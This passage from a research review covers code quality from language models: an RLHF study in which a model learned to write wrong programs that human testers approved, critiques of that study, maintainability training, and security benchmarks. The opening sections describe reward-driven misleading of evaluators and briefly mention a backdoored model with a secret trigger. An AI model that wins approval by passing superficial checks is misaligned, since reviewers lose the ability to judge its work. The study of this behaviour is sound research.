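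The reward based on two easy tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). For the full set of APPS tests, about 34 per problem, the correlation was only 0.49, so the two easy tests predicted human approval better than actual correctness did.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. They rated their confidence that it was correct on a five-step scale from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. They earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one.

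After the training, the share of programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. The students' verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3% and not far from the 50% that coin flips would give. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the students' approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so less effort doesn't explain the extra errors.

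### How the wrong programs got through

Wen and colleagues examined the programs and the students' explanations and found that a wrong program from the original model typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed all three to five of a student's tests, even though the training had not used those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the APPS tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the student's first test.

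The students also looked for familiar mistakes. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program looked up the previous two customers' banknotes without checking that there were two previous customers, which the students easily spotted. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious flaw and passed five tests.

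The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, often with nested loops and conditions. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which these programs often passed.

The loss of readability was more likely a side effect of training than something the model learned because confusing code fools people. No human judged any programs during the PPO training, and a tangled program received the same reward as a clear one with the same output. A model can pass two easy tests by piling up conditions that handle simple inputs, much as a model can special-case automated tests, and nothing in this reward discouraged that. The experiment doesn't show whether real reviewers would have rejected code they couldn't follow or approved it because they couldn't find the errors.

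The researchers also trained a version with a reward for passing all the APPS tests, and the students judged it on 160 problems. This time correctness improved, and approval of wrong programs rose much less. The weak reward was therefore probably the main cause of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

A classifier that read the model's internal activations did little better than guessing when it tried to identify the flawed programs in this study. A similar classifier had worked almost perfectly in earlier research, on a model trained to write flawed code whenever a secret trigger appeared.

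### How much does the experiment show?

This small study tested one 7-billion-parameter model on algorithm puzzles. Error rates rose for nine of the ten students, but the p-value for the increase was 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. A maintainer reviewing a change to a familiar project would have more context than these students, and possibly more time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators with different skills, or feedback more detailed than a yes-or-no verdict, could give different results. It's also unclear how a stronger model would affect the results, since it would write fewer wrong programs but might make subtler mistakes.

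Chandna, Fluri and Carroll make a more specific criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the study's code and found that the training software cut off each problem description after 384 tokens, which removed part of the text for roughly a third of the problems. A model that can't see the whole task may be unable to solve it but still able to pass the two easiest tests. The software also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code. That might explain the missing helper functions, since defining a function takes tokens, but it's a less obvious explanation for the extra branches.

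In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, they add that they would be somewhat surprised if these issues accounted for most of the effect on programming. The results for the model trained on all the tests support this view. Its correctness improved, presumably under the same limits, so truncation alone doesn't explain why the model trained with the weak reward failed to improve.

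The critique weakens the other half of the study more. In that half, models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, but during training the model saw fewer than 500 tokens of each. According to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues switched to a newer model, gave the full story to both it and the reward model, and made some smaller changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, but it hadn't improved in the original setup.

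Wen and colleagues reply that truncation is common in popular training software and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have the same problem. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

Chandna and colleagues' critique makes the size of the programming effect less certain but doesn't overturn the result, because they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations. The basic mechanism is still plausible, because when the reward is based on two easy tests, a wrong program that passes both earns the same reward as a correct one.

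### What can developers see in code?

How much harm an approval signal does depends partly on how often people are wrong. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured this with pairs of Python programs in which one was known to be better. Tests determined the better program in 660 pairs for correctness, CPU instruction counts in 352 pairs for efficiency, and a static analyser in 207 pairs for security. Eighteen developers took part, nearly all with more than two years of experience. Three of them judged each pair, and their majority view counted as the human answer.

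The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on efficiency and 59.7% on security. These scores give half credit when the developers didn't favour either program, which hides an important difference. The published figures imply the following breakdown:

| Attribute | Chose the better program | No preference | Chose the worse program | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 75% | 19% | 6% | 93% |
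| Efficiency | 70% | 11% | 20% | 78% |
| Security | 23% | 74% | 3% | 87% |

The developers rarely preferred the insecure program, but they rated the two programs as equally secure in 153 of the 207 security pairs. If a company collected preference pairs this way and dropped the ties, it would have only 54 pairs left, 47 of them labelled correctly. The efficiency comparisons gave plenty of labels, but more than a fifth of them were wrong.

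If reviewers can't tell MD5 from scrypt, training a model on their approval is unlikely to directly change which one it uses. Security could still change along with something reviewers do notice, such as the code's length or simplicity.

The developers' confidence was also a poor guide to how well they did. None of them reported low confidence on any of the three attributes, and they reported very high confidence more often for security (19.2%) than for efficiency (11.3%), even though they did worse on security.

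Some details of the study could make people seem better or worse at judging code than they are. Static analysers raise false alarms, so some of the "equally secure" verdicts may have been right. In the correctness pairs, a person had written every correct program and a language model every wrong one, so differences in style might have revealed which was correct. The wrong programs also didn't come from a model trained to pass a reader's checks, as they did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Developers would probably do worse on programs from a model trained that way.

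Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each pair, so Liu and colleagues estimate that three judgements would cost $6.10, even at California's minimum wage. Language models were far cheaper and did better than the developers on security and efficiency, where their best scores were 99.5% and 81.2%. The security score measures only agreement with an analyser, however. The developers did better on correctness, where the best model score was 68.9%, but tests can often check correctness more cheaply. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

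Developers often disagreed about which program was better when they had no specific criterion. Liu and colleagues had one model write two different programs for each of 309 tasks and asked three developers which they would use. Only 145 pairs, fewer than half, had a clear preference without conflicting votes.

### What do users vote for?

Much of the data on human preferences comes from websites where users request something, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It's often hard to tell which program is better just by reading the code. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) therefore built a site, described in *BigCodeArena*, that runs both programs before the vote and lets users try them and edit the code. They collected 4,731 votes on ten models, from conversations with at least two rounds in which the code had run.

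Fifteen language models were tested on predicting the votes, with and without seeing the output from running the code, such as screenshots and error messages. Thirteen predicted better with the output. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. But two related models got much worse, and the best accuracy was only 66.2%, with three options to choose from (either program or a tie). A reward model trained to imitate such votes could therefore add many errors to those the voters already make.

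The output helped most with diagrams and games, where a user can see whether the program did what it should. But a website that stores passwords with MD5 shows the same login page as one that uses scrypt, so voters who run the code probably learn more about its correctness and appearance but little about its security or maintainability.

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-IF*, asked whether people's votes on code follow test results or something else. They wrote 30 software-checkable instructions about style and structure, such as a maximum line length, a limit on the number of branches in a function or a particular documentation format. They added five of these to each task in two existing benchmarks and tested 31 models. They compared the results with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site with more than 800,000 votes on coding.

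A weighted average of the scores for passing tests and following instructions matched the ratings better than either score alone. On practical programming tasks, the best weight for following instructions was 40% when the researchers compared the models' scores and 70% when they compared only the rankings. Used alone, the instruction-following score predicted the rankings better than the test score on practical tasks but worse on contest problems.

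This is weaker evidence about users' tastes than it might seem. The researchers chose the weights that best fitted the ratings and could have put all the weight on one score, so the best mixture could not fit those ratings worse than either score alone. The improvement was clear, but they didn't check the weights on new models. The voters also hadn't asked for these styles. Models that follow instructions about line length probably follow other requests well too, and users may be voting for that instead of for tidy code. Zhong and colleagues also point to Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between code snippets from different models. Its rankings correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on popular correctness benchmarks.

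Asking for a particular style can also make code less correct. On the practical tasks, models solved an average of 5.8% fewer problems when given five instructions in a single prompt, and 9.3% fewer when given them one at a time and asked to revise the code after each. Claude 4 Opus was an exception, solving about 2% more problems with all five in a single prompt. It also followed the instructions best in that setting, but satisfied all five on only 47% of the tasks.

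## Does training make code easier to maintain?

A model can follow every instruction about style and still write code that's hard to change later. Training can clearly reduce the number of maintainability warnings from code analysers, but the most careful comparison so far found little improvement on measures that the training didn't target. Researchers have also studied maintainability less than speed or security. Of the 628 studies in Kadam's review, 335 were aimed at improving efficiency, 182 security, and 130 readability or maintainability.

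### Why maintainability is hard to reward

An attacker can exploit an insecure program as soon as it runs, so a developer can attack it during training and reward the model if the attack fails. Poor maintainability causes no problems until somebody has to change the code, and during training nobody knows what the change will be. Developers therefore train on things they can measure immediately, such as code smells, complexity, length or a judge's opinion of readability, though these measures can conflict even for a tiny function.

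Suppose a shop charges €4 to ship a parcel of up to 1 kg, €7 for up to 5 kg and €12 for anything heavier. A model might write either of these:

```python
def fee_a(kg):
    if kg <= 1:
        return 4
    if kg <= 5:
        return 7
    return 12

def fee_b(kg):
    return 4 + 3 * (kg > 1) + 5 * (kg > 5)
```

Both functions return the right fee for every weight. In `fee_b`, Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0.

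| Measure | `fee_a` | `fee_b` |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint warnings, apart from missing documentation | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 1 |
| Lines in the body | 5 | 1 |
| Readability | The three prices are visible | The reader has to add them up |
| Numbers to edit if the middle price rises to €8 | 1 | 2 |

`fee_b` scores better on complexity and length, Pylint rates the two equally, and most programmers would probably find `fee_a` easier to read. Only the last row matters to the shop. The 3 and the 5 in `fee_b` are differences between prices, so raising the middle price means changing both to 4. A programmer who changes only the 3 also raises the price of heavy parcels to €13. Yet if Yin and colleagues had used these two functions in their training pairs for low complexity or conciseness, `fee_b` would have been the preferred answer.

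A more direct test is to change the requirements and see how well the code works afterwards. MaintainCoder, a study Kadam describes, did this. Some systems of several cooperating models wrote code with a high Maintainability Index, a score that combines length, cyclomatic complexity and a count of operators and operands, but their code became less correct after the requirements changed. The index and cyclomatic complexity even moved in opposite directions, although the index includes cyclomatic complexity.

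### Ten techniques under the same conditions

For the review, Kadam searched three databases for work published between July 2021 and October 2026. A study qualified if it applied a technique to a language model, evaluated code that the model wrote or edited, and reported at least one number about a quality attribute other than correctness. The review probably misses some relevant work, because the full text was unavailable for 687 of the 1,777 reports that passed the first screening.

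Of the studies, 124 were about training, and only 15 of those measured any quality attribute besides the one the training was meant to improve. The literature therefore can't show whether, for instance, training a model to write faster code makes that code harder to read.

Kadam then re-ran ten techniques with the same models, tasks and number of model calls. Six of them leave the model unchanged:

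- a prompt that asks for quality
- a plan written before the code
- repeated feedback from analysers
- the model's own criticism
- a second copy of the model acting as a reviewer
- style guides and secure examples added to the prompt

The seventh is best-of-$n$ sampling, which here drops the programs that fail the examples in the prompt. Of the rest, it keeps the one with the fewest analyser warnings, weighted by severity.

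The other three are training methods, and all use tests and the same analysers (Pylint, Bandit and Safety). SFT trained the model on programs that passed their tests without any warnings. DPO used pairs of programs that both passed, and the preferred one had fewer warnings. The reinforcement learning, modelled on REAL, used GRPO with a reward for passing tests and having no warnings. Kadam applied these methods to two open models from Google, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B.

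Each trained model then wrote four programs per task, and the same ranking chose one. These are the results for the 31B model on tasks about readability and maintainability:

| Gemma 4 31B | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive complexity | Judge's score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one program | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 |
| Original, best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 |
| SFT, best of four | 16.7 | 8.5 | 4.54 |
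| DPO, best of four | 15.1 | 8.7 | 4.51 |
| Reinforcement learning, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 |

After reinforcement learning, the model's best of four programs had a third fewer issues than the original model's best of four. But the judge's score rose by only 0.03 points, and none of the training methods changed the score or the complexity by more than the margin of error. Almost all of the improvement in the judge's score came from choosing among four programs. Comparing the trained model's best of four with a single program from the original model would have made all of that improvement look like an effect of training.

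The 26B model did slightly better. Reinforcement learning again removed about a third of the issues. It also raised the judge's score by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, while SFT raised it by 0.10 and DPO lowered it by 0.08. These differences were small but larger than the margin of error.

The judge was Claude Opus 5.5, with a correction for length. A second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, gave similar results. Kadam and a colleague also rated a sample of the programs without knowing which technique had produced them. In their ratings, the three training methods were between 0.02 and 0.07 points better than best-of-four sampling, with a margin of error of 0.26. These differences are too small to be evidence of an improvement, though a modest one is still possible.

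The drop in issues is less impressive than it looks, because SonarQube, which counted them, also imports reports from the analysers used in training. Across the whole sample, Kadam did give higher ratings to code with fewer issues (a correlation of −0.81), but that relationship may not hold once a model is trained to reduce the count. For example, deleting unused imports removes issues but doesn't make a confusing function clearer.

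Another limitation is that the maintainability scores include programs that don't work, so a model could improve its scores by writing short programs that fail.

Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on the 31B model, ten of which involved training. Most of the techniques aimed at readability or maintainability improved the Pylint score over a single attempt, by up to 1.35 points out of 10. Only one of the 66 clearly beat best-of-$n$ sampling on the main measure of the attribute it was meant to improve, and one success in 66 could easily be chance. That technique, CodeChain, has a model revise its own code and involves no training.

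### What prompts do without training

Prompting for better code is a possible alternative to training. In Kadam's main experiment, with one program per task, a prompt that asked for quality increased the number of maintainability issues on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1 per 1,000 lines. It also made the programs 9–14% longer. The tasks already included requirements, such as rules for names or comments, so these results measure the effect of adding a general request. Asking for a specific quality may still help.

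The same prompt appeared to reduce issues when the model generated four programs per task, but picking the best of four programs without the prompt reduced them further, so the improvement came from the selection rather than the prompt.

In an experiment that Kadam cites, prompting a model to act as someone who follows best practices for maintainability reduced code smells and complexity but slightly lowered correctness. Adding worked examples to the prompt produced more working programs but also more code smells.

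Feeding analyser warnings back to the model reduced issues more than any training method did. For the 31B model, it cut them to 10.2 per 1,000 lines. But for all four models, the judge rated this code lower than code from best-of-four sampling. In a separate user study of automatic code revisions, human reviewers rejected 55% of those that had passed CodeQL's checks.

### The uneven cost in correctness

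Whether Kadam's training made the models worse at solving problems depends on the model and the benchmark:

| Model and training | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench | Contests after 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31B, original, one program | 96.1% | 69.9% | 27.7% |
| 31B, original, best of four | 94.0% | 74.4% | 29.1% |
| 31B, SFT | 87.4% | 78.3% | 27.3% |
| 31B, DPO | 85.5% | 77.8% | 28.0% |
| 31B, reinforcement learning | 88.3% | 79.8% | 28.1% |
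| 26B, original, one program | 89.2% | 77.1% | 23.0% |
| 26B, original, best of four | 86.4% | 79.7% | 24.1% |
| 26B, SFT | 88.7% | 82.3% | 24.0% |
| 26B, DPO | 90.5% | 76.7% | 22.9% |
| 26B, reinforcement learning | 92.9% | 77.5% | 22.8% |

On HumanEval+, the trained 31B models scored 8 to 11 points lower than a single attempt by the original model, while the 26B models showed no clear drop. On LiveCodeBench, the trained 31B models scored 8 to 10 points higher than the original's single attempt, but about half of that gain came from generating four programs instead of one. On contest problems published after both models' training data ended, no difference was larger than the margin of error.

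Kadam offers two explanations for the losses on HumanEval+. One is that the problems may have been in the original model's training data, in which case the later training could have disturbed memorised answers without affecting the model's ability to program. The other is that a model that already solves 96% of a benchmark has much more room to get worse than to improve. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but under either one the losses are weak evidence of how the model would do on new tasks.

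The training could have caused a small loss that neither test was precise enough to detect. The results on recent contests have a margin of error of about six points. On DeepSWE, which has longer tasks in real repositories, the 31B model's score fell by one to two points from 15.5%, which is also within the margin of error.

### Learning from the changes programmers make

Analyser warnings measure only a small part of maintainability, and scores from a model judge, such as CODAL's readability scores, may not match what programmers do. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) instead uses clean-ups that programmers have made to their own projects. If somebody rewrote a function to make it clearer, the new version is probably easier to maintain.

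The researchers collected changes to single files on GitHub and trained classifiers to find those that improved readability and maintainability, security, or one of three other criteria. They used several language models to discard changes that served more than one purpose and to write a task for each remaining change that its code could answer. The new version of the code became the preferred answer and the old version the rejected one. Adding pairs from programming contests and model-written code brought the total to more than 350,000 pairs.

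They used these to train reward models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. An optional instruction $p$, added to the task $x$, names the criterion to use. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(r_w-r_l) + \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid p,x)\right] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r_w+r_l)^2\right]$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. As in DPO, the first term depends only on the gap between the two answers, so scores of 102 and 100 would be as good as 1 and −1. The last term keeps the scores close to zero, and the middle term keeps the model able to predict good code. (The published formula gives the last term the opposite sign, which would reward extreme scores and is probably a misprint.)

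On about 1,500 held-out pairs for readability and maintainability, the largest Themis model picked the preferred version 87.6% of the time. The best existing reward model that Paul and colleagues tested managed 75.5%, and guessing would give 50%. They also trained versions of the 8B model on only some of the pairs:

| Pairs used to train the 8B model | Accuracy on correctness | Accuracy on readability and maintainability |
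|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Readability and maintainability only | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| All five criteria | 91.8% | 86.1% |

A model that has learned to recognise working code is therefore not very good at recognising maintainable code. But learning both doesn't seem to require a trade-off, because the version trained on everything did best on both. Some of its advantage may come from having more training data.

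These accuracy figures probably make Themis look better than it is. More than 90% of the held-out readability and maintainability pairs came from the same process as the training pairs, though from different repositories and later years. A model could score well by learning which changes this process selects, such as those that language models recognise as clean-ups. The pairs also don't show whether the new version made the next change easier.

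Paul and colleagues present Themis as a source of rewards for training, though their main experiments use it to score existing code and don't train a code generator with it. A generator trained with Themis could learn to exploit mistakes in its scores, but their tests of whether superficial tricks can fool Themis cover only correctness.

Kadam counts only five studies that used a reward model in training for readability or maintainability, compared with 16 that used static analysers. Few studies both required the code to pass tests and measured its quality with a tool that hadn't supplied the training signal. It is therefore unclear whether a generator trained on scores like Themis's would write code that is easier to change or code that only looks tidier.

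### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Evidence from real projects better reflects maintainability in practice. It shows that code that passes tests can still be far from acceptable quality, but it can't isolate the effect of any alignment method, because the models differ in size, data and every stage of training.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 patches by five models. Nearly all the patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without knowing who or what had written it.

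The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the merge rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than the pass rates, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed.

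Some patches were rejected because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others were rejected over maintainability, because they were too verbose or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed between models with similar pass rates. GPT-5 did considerably worse on code quality than the Claude models, and most of the progress from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in quality.

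The maintainers judged each patch as submitted, but a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompts might fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. The newest model in the study is from 2025. The human patches for these tasks also changed only about 17 lines on average, so there were few opportunities to damage a project's structure. An earlier METR study looked at much larger changes, averaging over 500 lines, but it covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

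FrontierCode, a newer benchmark, scores repository patches for quality as well as correctness. In Kadam's tests of the strongest models of 2026, counting quality lowered scores by only 1 to 8 points. Newer models may write tidier patches, but a language model judges the quality and may be more lenient than a maintainer.

Sun and colleagues found in their patching experiment that improving one quality attribute often made another worse, but they varied the prompts and feedback, not the training. Practitioners in their workshops warned that generated code could build up technical debt, the extra work created later by shortcuts taken now. A study of GitHub projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor supports this concern. According to Kadam, development sped up only temporarily, but analyser warnings and complexity stayed higher.

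### When agents extend their own code

SlopCodeBench, which Kadam describes, directly tests whether coding agents write code that is easy to change. It has them repeatedly extend their own solutions to meet a series of requirements. The best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints. The code's structure got worse over time in 77% of runs, and the agents' code was about twice as verbose and as badly structured as code from 473 open-source Python projects. When asked for quality, the agents wrote better code at first, but it then deteriorated just as quickly.

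When Kadam ran SlopCodeBench on thirteen current models, the code of those that solved more DeepSWE tasks also deteriorated less (a correlation of −0.97). This suggests that models can get better at solving problems without writing less maintainable code. But three of the models solved fewer than 20% of the DeepSWE tasks and the other ten solved more than 50%, and a gap like that can produce a strong correlation even if there's little relationship among the stronger models.

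## How far apart are working code and secure code in the strongest models?

On the hardest of the tests below, leading models of 2026 write working code for about nine tasks in ten, but code that is also secure for only about three in ten. The difference is much smaller on single functions. These tests compare finished models, so they can show progress between releases but can't easily show which part of training caused it.

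### Rebuilding features that people got wrong

The hardest test is SusVibes, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* "Vibe coding" means describing software to an AI agent in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review. In each task, an agent must add a feature to a real Python project. The programmer who originally wrote that feature introduced a vulnerability, which was later fixed.

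The researchers started from more than 20,000 security fixes and kept those that also changed the project's tests. For each one, they took the version just before the fix and had an agent delete the vulnerable feature. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. The tests from before the fix check whether the new code works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether the old vulnerability has returned. A task is valid only if the original vulnerable code works but fails the security tests, and the fixed version passes both sets of tests. People then reviewed the security tests and rewrote any that depended on details of the original fix.

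The published benchmark has 186 tasks and covers 79 types of weakness. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the average feature takes 175 lines. On average, 67 tests check whether a feature works, and only 3.5 check whether it's secure.

One task is to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a web framework. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that works but returns immediately if an account has no usable password. The secure version still runs a dummy check in that case, so that every response takes about the same time. Without this, an attacker can measure response times to find out which usernames exist.

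Of the combinations of model and agent program that Zhao and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent solved the most tasks. It produced working code for 57.0% of them, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions were insecure.

### The same test in 2026

*Capability Without Security*, a July 2026 study by Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report, repeated the test with newer models. Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash on a 200-task version of SusVibes, running each model in its developer's own agent software. Checkmarx, which sells tools for finding security flaws, initiated and funded the study, but The Weather Report kept control of the design and conclusions.

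*Zombie CVEs*, a summary by the funder Checkmarx, reports that the models wrote working code for 83–95% of the tasks, up from 44–61% a generation earlier. The code was both working and secure for 24–36% of the tasks.

Some published descriptions of these results are wrong or misleading. The 24–36% is the share of all tasks for which a model's patch both works and is secure, but the page that introduces the study describes it as the share of *working* code that is secure. Checkmarx reports that 65–75% of working patches brought back the old vulnerability. If a model solves at most 95% of the tasks and does so securely on 36%, at least 38% of its working patches are secure, so at most 62% are insecure. Subtracting the 24–36% from 100% gives a range close to Checkmarx's, but that range also includes patches that didn't work.

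Checkmarx also argues that AI code is becoming less safe, because the gap between the pass rate and the joint rate grew from 38 to 63 points in one generation of Claude models. This gap is the share of tasks for which a model writes working but insecure code. It can grow even if the model handles security as before. Suppose 70% of a model's working programs are insecure, whatever its pass rate. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 90%, the gap widens from 35 to 63 points, but the joint rate also rises, from 15% to 27%.

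The joint rate probably rose from the earlier Claude model to the newer one. The newer model's rate is at least 24%, and the earlier model's was at most 23% if it solved no more than 61% of the tasks, the top of the published range. A company that accepts any code that passes its tests would still end up with more vulnerable code than before, because many more of the insecure programs now work.

Kabanov tried several ways to improve security without changing the models. A one-line reminder to follow good security practice raised the joint rate by 1 to 8 points. In a small check, setting reasoning effort to maximum didn't improve security and halved the number of working patches. Threat modelling, in which the agent considers possible attacks before writing code, worked better. It raised the joint rate to 43–49% but used about twice as many tokens. Adding a security review afterwards raised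 the rate to 47–56% but used about two and a half times as many tokens.

In the failures that Kabanov analysed, the agents named the exact defence they needed in their threat models and then left it out of the code. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues also suggests that knowing about a weakness isn't enough to avoid it. Telling Claude Sonnet 4 which weakness to avoid raised the joint rate only from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to pick the likely weaknesses from a list, it chose about seven per task. The joint rate was then 14.5%, but the pass rate fell from 57% to 50%.

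Kabanov's joint rates don't apply to programming in general, because SusVibes contains only features that somebody has already built insecurely. Checkmarx acknowledges that models would probably reintroduce fewer vulnerabilities in everyday code.

On the other hand, the rates may be too high even for these tasks, because agents can find or recall the answers. *Agent Security League*, a run of SusVibes by another security company, Endor Labs, found that agents worked out the expected fix from a project's version history. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), which tested models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, found that agents also recalled published fixes, which inflated some scores. If either happened in Kabanov's runs, the true joint rates are lower.

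The security tests in SusVibes also check only for the original vulnerability. A similar benchmark, *SecureVibeBench* (2025), adds a static analyser and classes patches as "correct but suspicious" if they avoid the known flaw but trigger new warnings.

### Are newer models safer?

Two studies have followed families of models over several releases, both with CWEval, which tests and attacks single functions. The first, by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, is *Smarter, but Not Safer*, a paper for ICSME 2026, a conference on software maintenance. They tested four successive versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten attempts at every task:

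| Newest model in the family | Joint rate within ten attempts | Gap to the pass rate | Change in the gap since the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.5% | 10 points | −21.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 17.7 points | −12.9 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 25.2 points | −1.9 points (not significant) |

The last column comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between tasks.

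In GPT and Claude, the gap between working code and secure code narrowed by roughly five points from the first version to the second, and by two to four times as much by the fourth. Cannavale and colleagues call the improvement practically marginal because they put it at about five points, so their paper's title is too pessimistic about these two families.

The second study, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, covers 32 models from seven other release lines, five of them with openly available weights. It also includes OpenAI's models, but mostly different versions. With one attempt per task, the newest flagship in every line had a higher joint rate than its first. All five open lines also narrowed the gap, so Llama's lack of progress isn't typical of open models.

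Google's models show why the gap alone is a poor measure of progress. From Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap only narrowed from about 31 points to 28. But the pass rate rose from 69% to 94%, and the share of programs that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%. Among working programs, the share that were secure rose from roughly 55% to 70%.

Models improve less steadily on individual weaknesses. Nearly every model in both studies fails on log injection, where a program writes a user's text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can forge entries. Some newer models also make mistakes that older ones avoided. In tests for reading outside the bounds of memory, all the working programs from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were vulnerable, while those from the first versions in their families were safe. Cannavale and colleagues attribute this to the newer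 models writing more ambitious low-level code.

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* describes a similar change in the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Earlier models solved one task with a plain text search, but the newer ones treat the user's search term as a regular expression, a more flexible kind of pattern, so an attacker can supply one that takes extremely long to match. However, CWEval has only one or two tasks for several weaknesses, so these reversals might not extend to other programs.

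Upgrading can therefore make particular kinds of code less secure, and so can choosing a smaller model. Nine comparisons between a flagship and a cheaper model from the same family showed a significant difference, and in eight of them the cheaper model had the wider gap between working and secure code. The exception was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Veracode's flat average

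Veracode, which also sells code-security tools, has published a series of less favourable results. In the test described in its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), a model completes 80 functions, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weaknesses, and Veracode's own static analyser checks the code. Veracode reports that nearly all of the code compiles, but compiling is much easier than passing functional tests, so its score is closer to a plain security rate than to a joint rate.

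The average was about 55% in spring 2026 and 56% in summer. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes it as unchanged over four years and more than 100 models. In the summer round, GPT-5.5 scored highest at 68%, and six of the eleven new models scored between 50% and 53%. In autumn the average rose to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol both scored 73%. Much of the gain was in cross-site scripting.

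A flat average can hide progress by individual developers, because each round includes different models. Veracode (2025) scored Claude Opus 4.1 at 49% in October 2025. By the following summer, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. OpenAI's scores fell from 70% for GPT-5 to 68% for GPT-5.5, a difference of only one or two tasks out of 80.

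The average also depends heavily on the choice of weaknesses. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker inserts a script into a web page, makes up a quarter of the tasks. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) gives a pass rate of only 15% for it. If the overall average is 56%, the other three weaknesses must average about 70%. Raising the pass rate for cross-site scripting from 15% to 39% would alone lift the overall average to 62%. The autumn improvement could therefore come largely from models learning one habit, which is useful but much narrower than learning to write secure code. Log injection, which nearly every model fails in CWEval, makes up another quarter of the tasks.

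### Why the levels differ

The three tests give very different impressions of the same generation of models:

| Test | What the model writes | What counts as a success | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veracode | One function | The analyser doesn't find the weakness | 56% on average in summer, 62% in autumn |
| CWEval | One function | The code works and resists an attack | 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
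| SusVibes | A feature in a large project | The code works and the old vulnerability is gone | 24–36% for four models |

Gemini 3.1 Pro took both CWEval and SusVibes. It wrote working code for 94% of the CWEval tasks and at least 83% of the SusVibes tasks, so the difference in joint rates comes mostly from security. (Kabanov ran it as an agent, which could also have affected the results.)

The selection of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Each SusVibes task is based on a security mistake that a programmer actually made, so the insecure solution is often the obvious one. The agent may also need to find a safeguard elsewhere in the project. In one task, the new code has to call an existing function that rejects dangerous options.

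In a small task, by contrast, the programming language or library can determine whether working code is secure. One CWEval weakness concerns signed tokens, which a program should accept only if they use a particular signing algorithm. According to *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, the same models produced this weakness in 73% of their working Go programs but only 4% of their working Python programs, because the Python library decodes a token only if the programmer specifies the algorithm.

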